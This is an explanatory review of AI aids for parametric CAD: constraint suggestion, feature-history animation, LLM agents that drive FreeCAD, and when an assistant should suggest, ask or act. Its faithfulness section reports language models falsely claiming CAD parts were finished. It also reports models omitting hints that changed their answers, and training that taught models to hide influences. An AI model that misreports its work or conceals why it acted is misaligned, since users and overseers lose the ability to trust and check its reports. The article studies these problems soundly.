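| Median of the twenty | 60 | 51 |
| Largest (581 items) | 490 | 401 |

At five seconds per animation, a designer would need a little over four minutes for the median sketch with default constraints and 33 minutes for the largest. Veuskens and colleagues reply that the counts are for finished sketches, and they hope designers will handle suggestions as they draw. Designers can also select part of a sketch and see only the suggestions for that part.

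That is a fair answer for new sketches, but it helps less with another use the researchers propose, improving a finished model that somebody else has shared online. In that case the whole list appears at once, and the person reading it didn't draw the part and may not know which relations matter.

### Finding out how a face came about

Before editing a shared model, a designer needs to know which operations control the part they want to change, and the shape alone doesn't show this. *History in Motion* (Veuskens, Ramakers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cube with rounded edges. If its creator sketched the base, extruded it and rounded the edges with fillets, the sketch sets the width of one side, the extrusion sets its height and the fillets set its corner radius. If the creator instead sketched that side with rounded corners and then extruded it, the sketch sets all three. To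 make the cube taller, the designer would have to edit the extrusion in the first case and the sketch in the second.

In the version of Fusion that Veuskens and colleagues used, users could right-click a face to find the feature that first created it. *CADModelScope* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that selecting a face in Fusion also marks the operation that last modified it. Neither shortcut shows everything that happened in between, so History in Motion searches the feature history for every operation that contributed to the selected face.

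Take the plate with four holes again, and suppose the designer has rounded its corners to a 10 mm radius. If the designer selects the top face, the search works as follows:

1. History in Motion looks for the feature that created the face and finds the extrusion.
2. It checks what the extrusion started from. The answer is a sketch, so the backward search stops.
3. It goes through the whole history again and compares the face before and after each feature. A feature counts as a modification if it changes the face's area, its centre, or its number of edges or corners. The fillet qualifies because it raises the number of edges from 8 to 12 and trims the area from about 9,399 to 9,313 mm².

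The result is the sketch, the extrusion and the fillet. If the designer had selected a rounded corner instead, the backward search would have taken longer, because the fillet created that face from an edge and the extrusion created that edge from the sketch.

The tool has to make the comparison in the third step because Fusion lets add-ins look up which faces a feature created, but not which ones it modified. The test is sensible, but it would miss, for example, a feature that rotated a face about its own centre, since none of the measured values would change.

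History in Motion then plays the operations on the model, starting with the most recent one so the clip opens with the part as the designer currently sees it. Each operation takes 2 to 10 seconds, and the rest of the model turns transparent. For a fillet, the radius varies between zero and its actual value. A panel beside the animation lists the operations and has a shortcut for editing each one. If the sketch at the bottom of the list was drawn on a face of an earlier solid, a "show more" button continues the search from that face.

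All this happens in a second Fusion window, on a copy of the model. CODA instead changes values in the real model during an animation and restores them afterwards. Using a copy seems safer, because a crash during a preview can't leave the designer's model altered.

Knowing a face's history can prevent a bad edit. Veuskens and colleagues describe a designer who wants to change the diameter of a hole. The animation shows that a mirror feature links this hole to one on the opposite side of the part, so both will change. The designer can go ahead or remove the mirror feature first. In another example, selecting one threaded rod shows that a circular pattern produced all the rods from a single design.

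Like Fusion's timeline, though, the animation only shows which sketch to look at, so the designer still has to open that sketch to see which constraints position the holes.

The animations cover 20 types of feature. Veuskens and colleagues counted the features in 995,214 Onshape models and found that these 20 types accounted for 95.3% of about 7.8 million operations, and that 90% of the models used no other types. Features of other types still appear in the panel, but without an animation.

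These percentages measure how common the feature types are, not how well the tool performs, because the add-in works only with Fusion files and didn't run on the Onshape models. Those models averaged just under eight operations each, whereas the paper presents the tool as a help with histories of hundreds. A long history has more chances to include an unsupported feature, so full coverage is probably less common among the models designers most need help with.

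### Four kinds of explanation

CODA and History in Motion provide different kinds of explanation, and a designer may need several kinds before accepting an AI edit. The plate example illustrates four.

| Explanation | The designer's question | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What will happen if I accept this? | Enlarging one hole will enlarge all four. | CODA's animations |
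| Provenance | How did this geometry come about? | An extrusion made the top face and a fillet trimmed it. | History in Motion |
| Reason | Why is the tool suggesting this? | All four holes measure 8 mm. | CODA's notes on matching sizes |
| Alternatives | What else could I choose? | Keep the holes 15 mm from the edges, or keep them 90 mm apart. | CODA's competing suggestions |

When a designer is deciding on a constraint, the consequence is usually the most useful of these. The designer knows the plate, so they can judge what would happen to it without understanding how the tool works. If the holes shouldn't grow together, the designer can refuse the suggestion, however good the reasons for it are.

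Research on explaining AI often focuses on how a change would affect a model's output rather than the design. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews how software presents explanations to its users. One technique it describes is the counterfactual explanation, which shows how a small change to a model's input would change its output. In CODA, a counterfactual explanation might show that the suggestion to make the holes equal would disappear if one of them measured 8.1 mm. This wouldn't show how the plate would behave, but it could help a designer who wonders why an expected suggestion never appeared.

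An accurate reason can still be weak, as the phone holder example showed. When a language model writes the reason, it is also unclear whether that is the real one. Users also need reasons to understand how a design model was built. A user can see from the feature history that a colleague mirrored a hole, but not whether the two holes have to match or the colleague was just saving time.

Some researchers want to record such reasons while the designer still remembers them. For *Lost in Translation*, Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) recorded designers thinking aloud as they modelled, because AI systems need information about decisions and unfinished tasks that a CAD file doesn't contain. The recordings could provide this information, but designers would have to talk through their work, and people don't always say why they did something.

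A list of alternatives helps only if it includes the right one. CODA, for example, does not recognise symmetry or repeated patterns as such, which Veuskens and colleagues leave to future work. A designer who sees three clear animations might pick the best one without considering a fourth possibility that the tool can't offer. The phone holder has at least five plausible rules, and a beginner may not realise if some are missing from the list.

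The mirrored hole shows that these explanations overlap, because a designer who asks where the hole came from also learns what will happen if it changes. But provenance doesn't always reveal the consequences of an edit. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a designer positions a hole in Fusion by its distance from two straight edges. Somebody then rounds a corner in an earlier sketch, and one of those edges becomes a curved surface. Fusion drops the broken constraint without a warning. The hole stays where it is, but no longer follows the edge when the part changes size. Onshape reports an error in the same situation.

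Looking up the hole's history beforehand would have told the designer which sketch it came from, but not that rounding the corner would detach the hole. A preview could show this if it tested the edit's effect on every later operation, not only on the corner. Veuskens and colleagues suggest a similar feature as a future addition to History in Motion. It would show the impact of a change before the designer commits to it, which interface researchers call feedforward.

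### What testing has found

Veuskens and colleagues propose studying how beginners use CODA and whether it helps experts. They also propose comparing History in Motion with searching the history by hand, which they accept may give a better overall understanding when a designer plans many changes.

Deng and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on their own Fusion add-in, CADModelScope, which uses diagrams instead of animations. One diagram shows which operations depend on which, another traces the dependencies of a selected operation, and a third groups closely connected operations into clusters, each with a picture of the geometry it produces. The design draws on Cheng, Olechowski and Zhou's *It's a Complete Haystack* (2025), which identified nine problems that designers have with dependencies, including broken references and disorganised histories.

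The study's results cover eight of the ten people recruited, all of whom had mechanical engineering backgrounds. Four people used the add-in for the first two tasks and worked without it on the third, while the other four did the reverse. Each task had a ten-minute limit.

| Task | With CADModelScope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find one sketch in a guitar model with 191 operations | 253 seconds on average | 152 seconds on average |
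| Group the 23 operations that form the guitar's neck | 86% accuracy | 76% accuracy |
| Repair an unintended change in a cooling pipe | 3 of 4 people finished | 2 of 4 people finished |

Neither the time difference nor the accuracy difference was statistically significant, and with so few people, both could easily be chance. One person in the group that had the add-in for the first task didn't use it. Deng and colleagues also excluded two people who couldn't make a meaningful attempt at the second or third task without the tool, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

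How people worked is more informative than the averages. Without the add-in, three of the four people looking for the sketch clicked through the sketches in order or at random, and two missed the right one the first time. With it, three people went to the cluster that contained the right part of the guitar and traced the dependencies from there. This search was more systematic but slower in this test, perhaps because people had to learn to read the diagrams. Deng and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with larger models, which seems plausible, but they haven't tested it.

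In the grouping task, the add-in's clusters included three operations unrelated to the guitar's neck, and three of the four people using the add-in accepted them without enough checking. The mistakes caused no errors in the model, so nothing prompted those people to look again. The clusters are guesses about which operations belong together, whereas History in Motion lists operations that created or changed the selected face, so it should produce fewer mistakes of this kind. But its users might still assume that a short, tidy list is complete.

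There is hardly any new evidence about the Hasselt tools themselves. In the abstract of a thesis that covers both tools, Veuskens claims only that they show potential to make parametric modelling less complex.

The work continues at Bricsys, which wants to add guided help with parameters and dimensions to BricsCAD but says the project is still in the research phase. Raf Ramakers, who leads the Hasselt research group, says intelligible software should show why it proposes certain options and the advantages and disadvantages of each.

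UHasselt's project record, *Intelligibility in Variational Direct Modeling*, gives an end date of 31 December 2026 and lists no results. Variational direct modelling is direct modelling with constraints that keep chosen relationships in place. CODA's method should carry over fairly well because it starts from the current geometry. History in Motion would be harder to adapt because it searches a list of features that a direct model may not have.

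## Does an assistant's written explanation report how it reached its recommendation?

When CODA notes that two edges have the same length, that match triggered the suggestion. An assistant built on a language model usually has no such fixed rule behind its suggestions. It generates its explanation as text, like the rest of its output, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the recommendation.

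A faithful explanation reports what led the system to its output, whereas a justification gives reasons to accept the output, whether or not they helped produce it. Experiments show that language models' explanations often leave out something that changed the answer. None of these experiments used CAD tasks, but CAD assistants use the same kind of model.

### From a request to a CAD command

Mallis, Karadeniz and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Assistant*, describe a research system that operates FreeCAD through a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works in a loop:

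1. The language model receives the user's request and a description of the tools it can use.
2. It writes a plan for the next step in ordinary prose.
3. It writes Python code to carry out that plan.
4. FreeCAD runs the code and updates the CAD model.
5. The result goes back to the language model, as a list of the geometry or a picture of it, and the loop starts again. It ends when the language model writes a plan to stop.

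In one example, a user asks for constraints on a square with rounded corners. The system lists the lines and arcs, then plans to join their endpoints, keep the straight edges horizontal or vertical, make the arcs equal and keep them tangent to the edges. It applies these constraints over several rounds and finishes by stating that the sketch is properly constrained.

The feedback in the loop is necessary because language models can't reliably predict what their own CAD commands will do. In a test on 700 sketches, Mallis and colleagues added a tool that analyses constraints and their effect on the geometry. The score for leaving the geometry where it belonged rose from 0.747 to 0.979, where 1 is perfect, and the score for matching the original sketches' constraints rose from 0.329 to 0.484. An assistant's closing statement that a sketch is "properly constrained" is therefore weak evidence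 that it has the constraints its designer wanted.

*CADialogue* (2026), by Zhou, Company and Camba, describes an assistant that accepts speech, images and selected geometry as well as text, and turns the request into executable code. When the code fails, the assistant can correct itself or ask a person for help. It completed 64 of the study's 70 modelling tasks (91.43%) with text alone, and 67 (95.71%) once images helped with the failures. CADialogue also saves code that has worked, so it may answer a repeated request by reusing that code, without any new reasoning about the part.

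This way of working has spread beyond research systems. In July, a writer for the 3D-printing site Fabbaloo connected ChatGPT to FreeCAD and had it make a cube (*FreeCAD MCP Integration Lets ChatGPT Create and Edit 3D CAD Models*, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to control other software.

### What the assistant can show

An assistant like this can display four things, and a user can check some of them much better than others. The examples use the plate with four holes.

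| What the tool shows | Example | What the user can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A plan written before acting | "I will make the holes equal, then set one diameter." | The commands that follow |
| The commands it ran | Three "equal" constraints and one 8 mm diameter | The sketch and the feature history |
| The resulting change | All four holes measure 8 mm and change size together. | The model, by measuring and editing it |
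| A reason in prose | "I did this so the plate would be easier to revise." | The model, for whether revising is easier. For whether that was the motive, only the assistant's word |

The plan is more likely to have influenced the result than a reason written afterwards. In CAD-Assistant, the language model receives the plan as input when it writes the code, so the plan can affect what the code does. But the plan may not mention why the model chose it.

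The list of commands is most trustworthy when the CAD program records it, because an assistant's summary could leave something out. The code also explains part of the result faithfully. A line of code that sets a wall to 4 mm is why the wall is 4 mm thick, but it doesn't explain why the language model wrote 4 instead of 5.

Users also have reason to check the assistant's description of the change. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four language models that wrote code for simple mechanical parts. It compared each claim of completion with measurements from the CAD kernel, the component that computes solid geometry. When the models wrote the code in one go, they claimed to have finished 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of the 156 (14.1%), the part was a valid solid but the claim was wrong. One such part was a plate with four holes that went only 5 mm into 8 mm of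 material.

When the software did not accept "done" until the model had received measurements of its final part, such failures fell to 5 (3.2%). Many of the failures came from one bracket task whose instructions could reasonably be read in two ways. Without that task, the rate still fell from 11.1% to 1.4%.

Measuring didn't prevent every false claim. In one attempt to make a flanged bushing (a short sleeve with a rim), the model's final message correctly gave the hole as half the required length but still described the part as finished. The researchers could catch this because the claim was about geometry, which a CAD kernel can measure, but a kernel can't check whether a stated reason was the real one.

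### Tests with planted hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

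Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that suggested answers and other biasing features swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

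Young repeated the experiment with 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
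| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates also most resemble ordinary talk in a design office. A designer might easily type "you suggested 4 mm yesterday" or "our senior engineer thinks it should be 4 mm".

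The percentages depend on how researchers run and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

For CAD users, the difference between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning records mentioned the hint in some way, but 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a designer who sees only the assistant's final message would usually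 not learn about the influence.

There is some dispute about whether these tests still work on the newest models. Anthropic has said in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that its models no longer use the hints. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disagrees, though its authors claim only modest rigour. "CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning.

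The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports the reverse. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its reasoning steps were nearly as alike as when its answers agreed. Reasoning that leads equally well to "yes" and "no" can't explain why the model chose one of them. GPT-4o didn't show this pattern, and some models gave opposite answers in only a handful of cases.

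### Influences from files and training

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message. A CAD agent, however, gets much of its information through tools that read the open model, a parts library or project notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

Researchers gave 15 models questions that called for a judgment, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's preferences. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

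All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased.

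Training can also teach a model to use information without mentioning it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models were trained on arithmetic problems that came with hints, 75% of which were correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model increasingly followed even the wrong hints but seldom mentioned the hints in its reasoning. Four changes to the training made it mention them much more often, so the problem is at least partly fixable in arithmetic.

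An explanation that mentions more influences isn't necessarily more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model may mention a hint that didn't affect its answer. An assistant that listed every file in the project as an influence would seem open, but the designer couldn't tell from the list which one affected the recommendation.

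### A thicker wall

Suppose a bracket has an upright wall 50 mm tall, 40 mm wide and 3 mm thick, and a load of 100 N (about the weight of 10 kg) pushes sideways on its top edge. A designer asks an assistant to prepare the bracket for production. The assistant thickens the wall to 4 mm and writes, "I increased the thickness for strength."

The designer can confirm the thickness by measuring the wall. For the strength, a standard formula gives the bending stress at the foot of the wall:

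stress = 6*FL* / (*bt*²)

where *F* is the load, *L* the height, *b* the width and *t* the thickness. At 3 mm the stress is 83 MPa, and at 4 mm it is 47 MPa. If the designer allows the material 60 MPa, the old wall was too weak and the new one is strong enough.

For a more complicated shape, the designer could use finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes a system that runs this analysis once an agent marks its design as ready. A separate program does the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own design.

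The designer now knows that the wall is 4 mm thick and strong enough, but not why the assistant thickened it. The assistant may have used this formula. It may have read a note in the project folder from a manager who likes products to feel solid. Or it may have chosen 4 mm because most brackets in its training data had walls that thick. The measurement and the stress would be the same in all three cases.

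Strength doesn't fully explain the choice either. Any wall thicker than about 3.5 mm would meet the limit, so the stated reason explains why 3 mm was too thin, but not why the assistant chose 4 mm over 3.6 mm or 6 mm.

The designer could learn more by changing the load and asking again, which is the logic of the hint experiments. The original 3 mm wall is strong enough at 50 N, but at 400 N it needs to be about 7.1 mm thick. If the assistant recommends 4 mm every time, it probably isn't basing the thickness on the load. If the recommended thickness rises and falls with the load, strength probably plays a part, although something else might too. The test needs several repetitions because a language model can answer the same request differently. Few designers would do this for one wall, but a software company could test thousands of walls before releasing the tool.

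### Is a sound justification enough?

Some designers will reply that they don't care where the 4 mm came from, as long as the calculation is right. An engineer may also choose 4 mm out of habit and do the calculation afterwards, and nobody rejects the bracket for that. For a single edit that the designer can check, this reply is largely right, because the stress calculation helps the designer decide whether to keep the wall more than an account of the language model's inner workings would.

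But the justification has to be sound, and models seem to be worse at explaining a design change than at judging it. *EngIntervene* (2026) scored these skills separately on engineering design changes. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models scored 54% on choosing or judging a change and 47% on explaining why it would work, while the smallest scored 43% and 25%. All three scored only about 30% on checking for remaining or new risks. These results come from one family of models, and stronger models may do better. Still, even a true explanation, such as "for strength", could leave out that the wall is now too heavy or no longer fits the part beside it.

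A sound justification can also mislead when several options would satisfy it. Suppose an assistant recommends a particular supplier's bolt, saying that it can carry the load, and the designer checks the rating and confirms this. If ten cheaper bolts can also carry the load, the rating doesn't explain the choice. The assistant may have chosen that bolt because it had read only that supplier's catalogue. In that case, a faithful explanation would be useful to the designer because it would reveal that the search was too narrow.

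The actual cause of the recommendation also matters if the designer plans to check less in future. A designer who believes the assistant calculates strength may stop checking its walls. If the assistant was copying a common thickness, it could put the same 4 mm wall on a bracket that has to take 400 N. The stress would be about 188 MPa, more than three times the limit, and the assistant could still give "for strength" as its reason.

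One partial remedy is to ask the assistant to include predictions in its reasons. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, the agent had to submit a reason with each stent design, along with predictions of its peak strain, how much it would shorten and its inner diameter after springing back. A simulation could show whether the predictions were right. An assistant working on the bracket could write, "This lowers the stress at the foot of the wall from 83 to 47 MPa." The designer can check that sentence with one calculation, and it includes no claim about what led the assistant to choose 4 mm.

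## When should an assistant suggest, ask first or act?

The assistant that thickened the bracket's wall could have asked the designer first, or listed the change as a suggestion and waited. Questions interrupt people and wrong edits take time to repair, so the best choice depends on how likely the designer is to want the edit and how much trouble each kind of mistake would cause. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described how to calculate the best choice from these factors.

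Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* deals with software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or see the calendar, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user a question, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents this work to students as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

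### The rule and a worked example

Horvitz gives each option two values, called utilities. One is what the option is worth if the user wants the service, and the other is what it is worth if the user doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, then

expected utility = *p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

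Suppose a CAD assistant could add "equal" constraints to the four holes in the plate. The values below are invented. Doing nothing is still worth 4 if the designer wants the constraints, because the designer can add them by hand.

| Option | If the designer wants the edit | If not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −8 | 18*p* − 8 |
| Ask first | 8 | −1 | 9*p* − 1 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 4*p* |

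At *p* = 0.5, acting is worth 1, asking 3.5 and doing nothing 2, so the assistant should ask. To find where the best option changes, compare a bolder option with a more cautious one. Let *b* be how much better the bolder option is when the designer wants the edit, and *h* how much worse it is when the designer doesn't. The bolder option wins when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means when

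*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

The threshold for asking instead of doing nothing is 1/5, or 0.20, because *h* is 1 and *b* is 4. The threshold for acting instead of asking is 7/9, or about 0.78, because *h* is 7 and *b* is 2. The assistant should do nothing below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.78, and act above 0.78.

Suppose an easy undo command changes the value of an unwanted edit from −8 to −2. Acting is then only 1 worse than asking when the designer doesn't want the edit, and the threshold for acting falls to 1/3. If the value of an unwanted edit were above −1.5, asking would never be the best option, and the assistant should switch directly from doing nothing to acting as the edit becomes more likely to be wanted.

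Undo only helps if the designer notices the edit, though, and adding "equal" constraints to four 8 mm holes changes nothing on the screen. If designers notice half of the unwanted edits and the other half still cost 8, the average cost is 5 and the threshold for acting rises to 0.67. An assistant therefore has to draw attention to such edits before its maker can count on undo to lower their cost.

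The same method can handle a quiet suggestion, which the designer can ignore without answering. Similarly, users of LookOut's manual mode could set it to put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and they could hover over the icon to see the action. If a quiet suggestion is worth 6 when wanted and −0.2 when unwanted, the assistant should suggest the constraints once the probability that the designer wants them passes about 0.09, and switch to asking at about 0.29.

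### Where the numbers come from

This calculation depends on *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to edits that designers want 60% of the time. It would act, because it would calculate a value of 8.2 for acting and 7.1 for asking. The true values are 2.8 for acting and 4.4 for asking, so acting loses an average of 1.6 per edit compared with asking. With the easy undo, acting would be better even at 60%, so the easy undo also gives some protection against an overconfident assistant.

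Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, users want 90% of the edits rated at 0.9. Horvitz gives no figures for LookOut's calibration or accuracy. LookOut kept learning from whether users opened the calendar soon after reading a message. A CAD company could estimate *p* from which edits designers keep, but the estimate would be too high if designers left unwanted constraints in place because they hadn't seen them.

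In CAD, *p* also combines whether the designer wants a constraint with which one they want. Even if the designer certainly wants the cable hole in the phone holder constrained, each of five equally likely rules has a probability of only 0.20. LookOut dealt with a similar problem by doing less. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user continue. A CAD assistant could likewise add the constraints that are almost certain and list the possible rules for the hole.

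The utilities are guesses too, and small changes to them matter. If a question reduces utility by 3 instead of 1 because the designer is concentrating, the assistant should ask only at probabilities between 0.43 and 0.71. Horvitz expected an unwanted action to do more harm when the user was absorbed in another task, and inaction to do more harm when the user was in a hurry. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is probably easier for designers, who may have no idea whether a spoiled sketch is worth −8 but can say that they want to be asked unless the assistant is nearly certain.

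Timing also affects how disruptive a suggestion is. In data from several users, Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, though the delay levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait. A CAD assistant might similarly wait until the designer has finished drawing the four holes before mentioning their sizes.

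The most LookOut did was fill in an appointment, which the user could correct and still had to save. Editing a CAD model directly is riskier, because the designer may build other features on a mistake before noticing it. Thresholds that suited LookOut would probably be too low for an assistant that does this.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, long before LookOut, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank described these choices as ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. The table groups these levels and adds examples from the plate.

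| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The designer adds every constraint by hand. |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | A panel lists three ways to position the holes. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The assistant adds "equal" constraints after a click on "yes". |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto | The constraints take effect in ten seconds unless the designer cancels. |
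| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The constraints appear along with a message. |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked, or only if it decides to | The constraints appear without a message. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The designer has no say. |

Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant can change levels from one edit to the next. With the invented values, it would work at level 5 for an edit with a probability of 0.6 and at level 7 for one with a probability of 0.9.

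A tool may do some parts of a job alone and leave others to the user, so a single number for its level of automation doesn't describe most tools well. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore treats the level of automation separately for four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. CODA, for example, is highly automatic at every stage except choosing, which it leaves to the designer.

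How well people recover when automation fails depends on which stage of the task was automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment with a control task in which conditions kept changing. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was also worse when the human and the machine generated options together than when either did so alone.

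A designer has more time to recover than the operator of a fast-changing system, so these results may not carry over to CAD. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the broader criticism that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The ten levels also leave out reversibility. An assistant that acts and then informs the designer is at level 7 whether or not its edits can be undone, yet in the example, being able to undo them lowered the threshold for acting from 0.78 to 0.33.

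### Microsoft's guidelines

Twenty years after LookOut, Horvitz and others at Microsoft collected more than 150 recommendations for designing AI products and reduced them to 18 guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) notes that eight of the 18 correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. The guidelines most relevant to CAD follow, again with examples from the plate.

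| Guideline | What it could mean for the plate |
|---|---|
| 3. Time services based on context | Wait until the designer finishes the sketch before offering constraints. |
| 7 and 8. Make the service easy to request and to dismiss | One button asks for constraints, and one key clears the suggestions. |
| 9. Make correction easy | The designer can change one constraint and keep the rest. |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Offer three ways to position the holes instead of adding one. |
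| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | "All four holes measure 8 mm." |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | "If you reject this, I'll stop suggesting equal holes in this file." |
| 17. Provide global controls | A setting prevents the assistant from editing finished sketches. |

Guideline 16 is about how the user's actions will affect the AI's later behaviour, but in a CAD program it is easy to misread as being about previewing an edit.

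To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 people who worked in or studied human-computer interaction to look for examples in 20 popular products, such as navigation apps and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 313 examples of products following a guideline and 277 of products violating one. The guideline to explain why the system did something was among those violated most often, and products also often lacked global controls.

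This was a test of whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, not of whether products that follow them work better for their users, and none of the products was a CAD program. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* says that the list isn't a simple checklist and that designers will have to make trade-offs. For example, an assistant that asks when it is unsure, in line with guideline 10, may interrupt the user at a bad time, contrary to guideline 3. Designers can use Horvitz's calculation to weigh one against the other if someone can supply the numbers.

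### Can a tool be highly automatic and still under control?

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that automation and human control are separate scales, so a well-designed tool can have a high level of both. He calls the list of ten levels, which suggests that more automation always means less human control, "mind-limiting".

One of his examples is the phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. The user sees the picture before taking it and can tap the screen to change the focus. In another, a hospital patient squeezes a trigger for more pain relief, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents an overdose. The features he recommends include a continuous display of the objects the user is working on and "rapid, incremental, and reversible actions".

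Shneiderman doesn't want every system to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to work without waiting for anyone, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Taylor (2022), in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, adds that how controllable a system should be depends heavily on its context.

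One objection is that automation and control still compete within a single decision. A photographer can overrule the camera's choice of focus, but then that decision is no longer automatic. Shneiderman seems to allow for this in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, where he talks about automating some tasks while "preserving high levels of human control for creative and personal preference tasks". That is a sensible way to divide decisions between the person and the machine, but it doesn't give both of them full control of the same one. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* of his later book interprets his goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision.

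Shneiderman's argument is more convincing for a whole tool than for each decision within it. Parametric CAD supports his case. A designer who types 160 into the width box gets a new plate without redrawing anything, and has more control over its shape than someone drawing by hand. But this works because the designer chose the rules that link the width to the rest of the plate. If an assistant chooses those rules, the designer can still change the width but has less control over how the rest of the plate changes with it.

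Without a way to measure control, it is hard to tell whether such a designer has more or less of it. Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures are still needed. He also leaves open how people can keep their skills and stay alert when a machine does most of the work.

### Two ways to design a gear train

*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025) reports a small Autodesk Research study that compared a highly automatic tool with a step-by-step one for designing gear trains, the sets of gears and shafts that transmit rotation and change its speed. Both tools are built on GearFormer, an AI model that generates a gear train as a sequence of parts and positions, much as a chatbot generates a sentence word by word. At each step, GearFormer assigns a probability to every possible next item. It can take the most likely item every time,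 or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities to produce more varied designs.

In Explore mode, the user enters the required speed ratio, the position and direction of the output, and the number of designs to generate. GearFormer produces complete gear trains, and a simulator discards any with colliding or incompatible parts. The remaining designs are physically possible but may not meet the requirements. The user can sort them by cost or by how closely they match the requirements.

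In Copilot mode, the user builds the gear train one part at a time. GearFormer ranks the possible next parts, and transparent gears show where each could go, with a percentage beside each position. The user can accept the top recommendation or choose something else, and GearFormer recalculates its recommendations after every choice.

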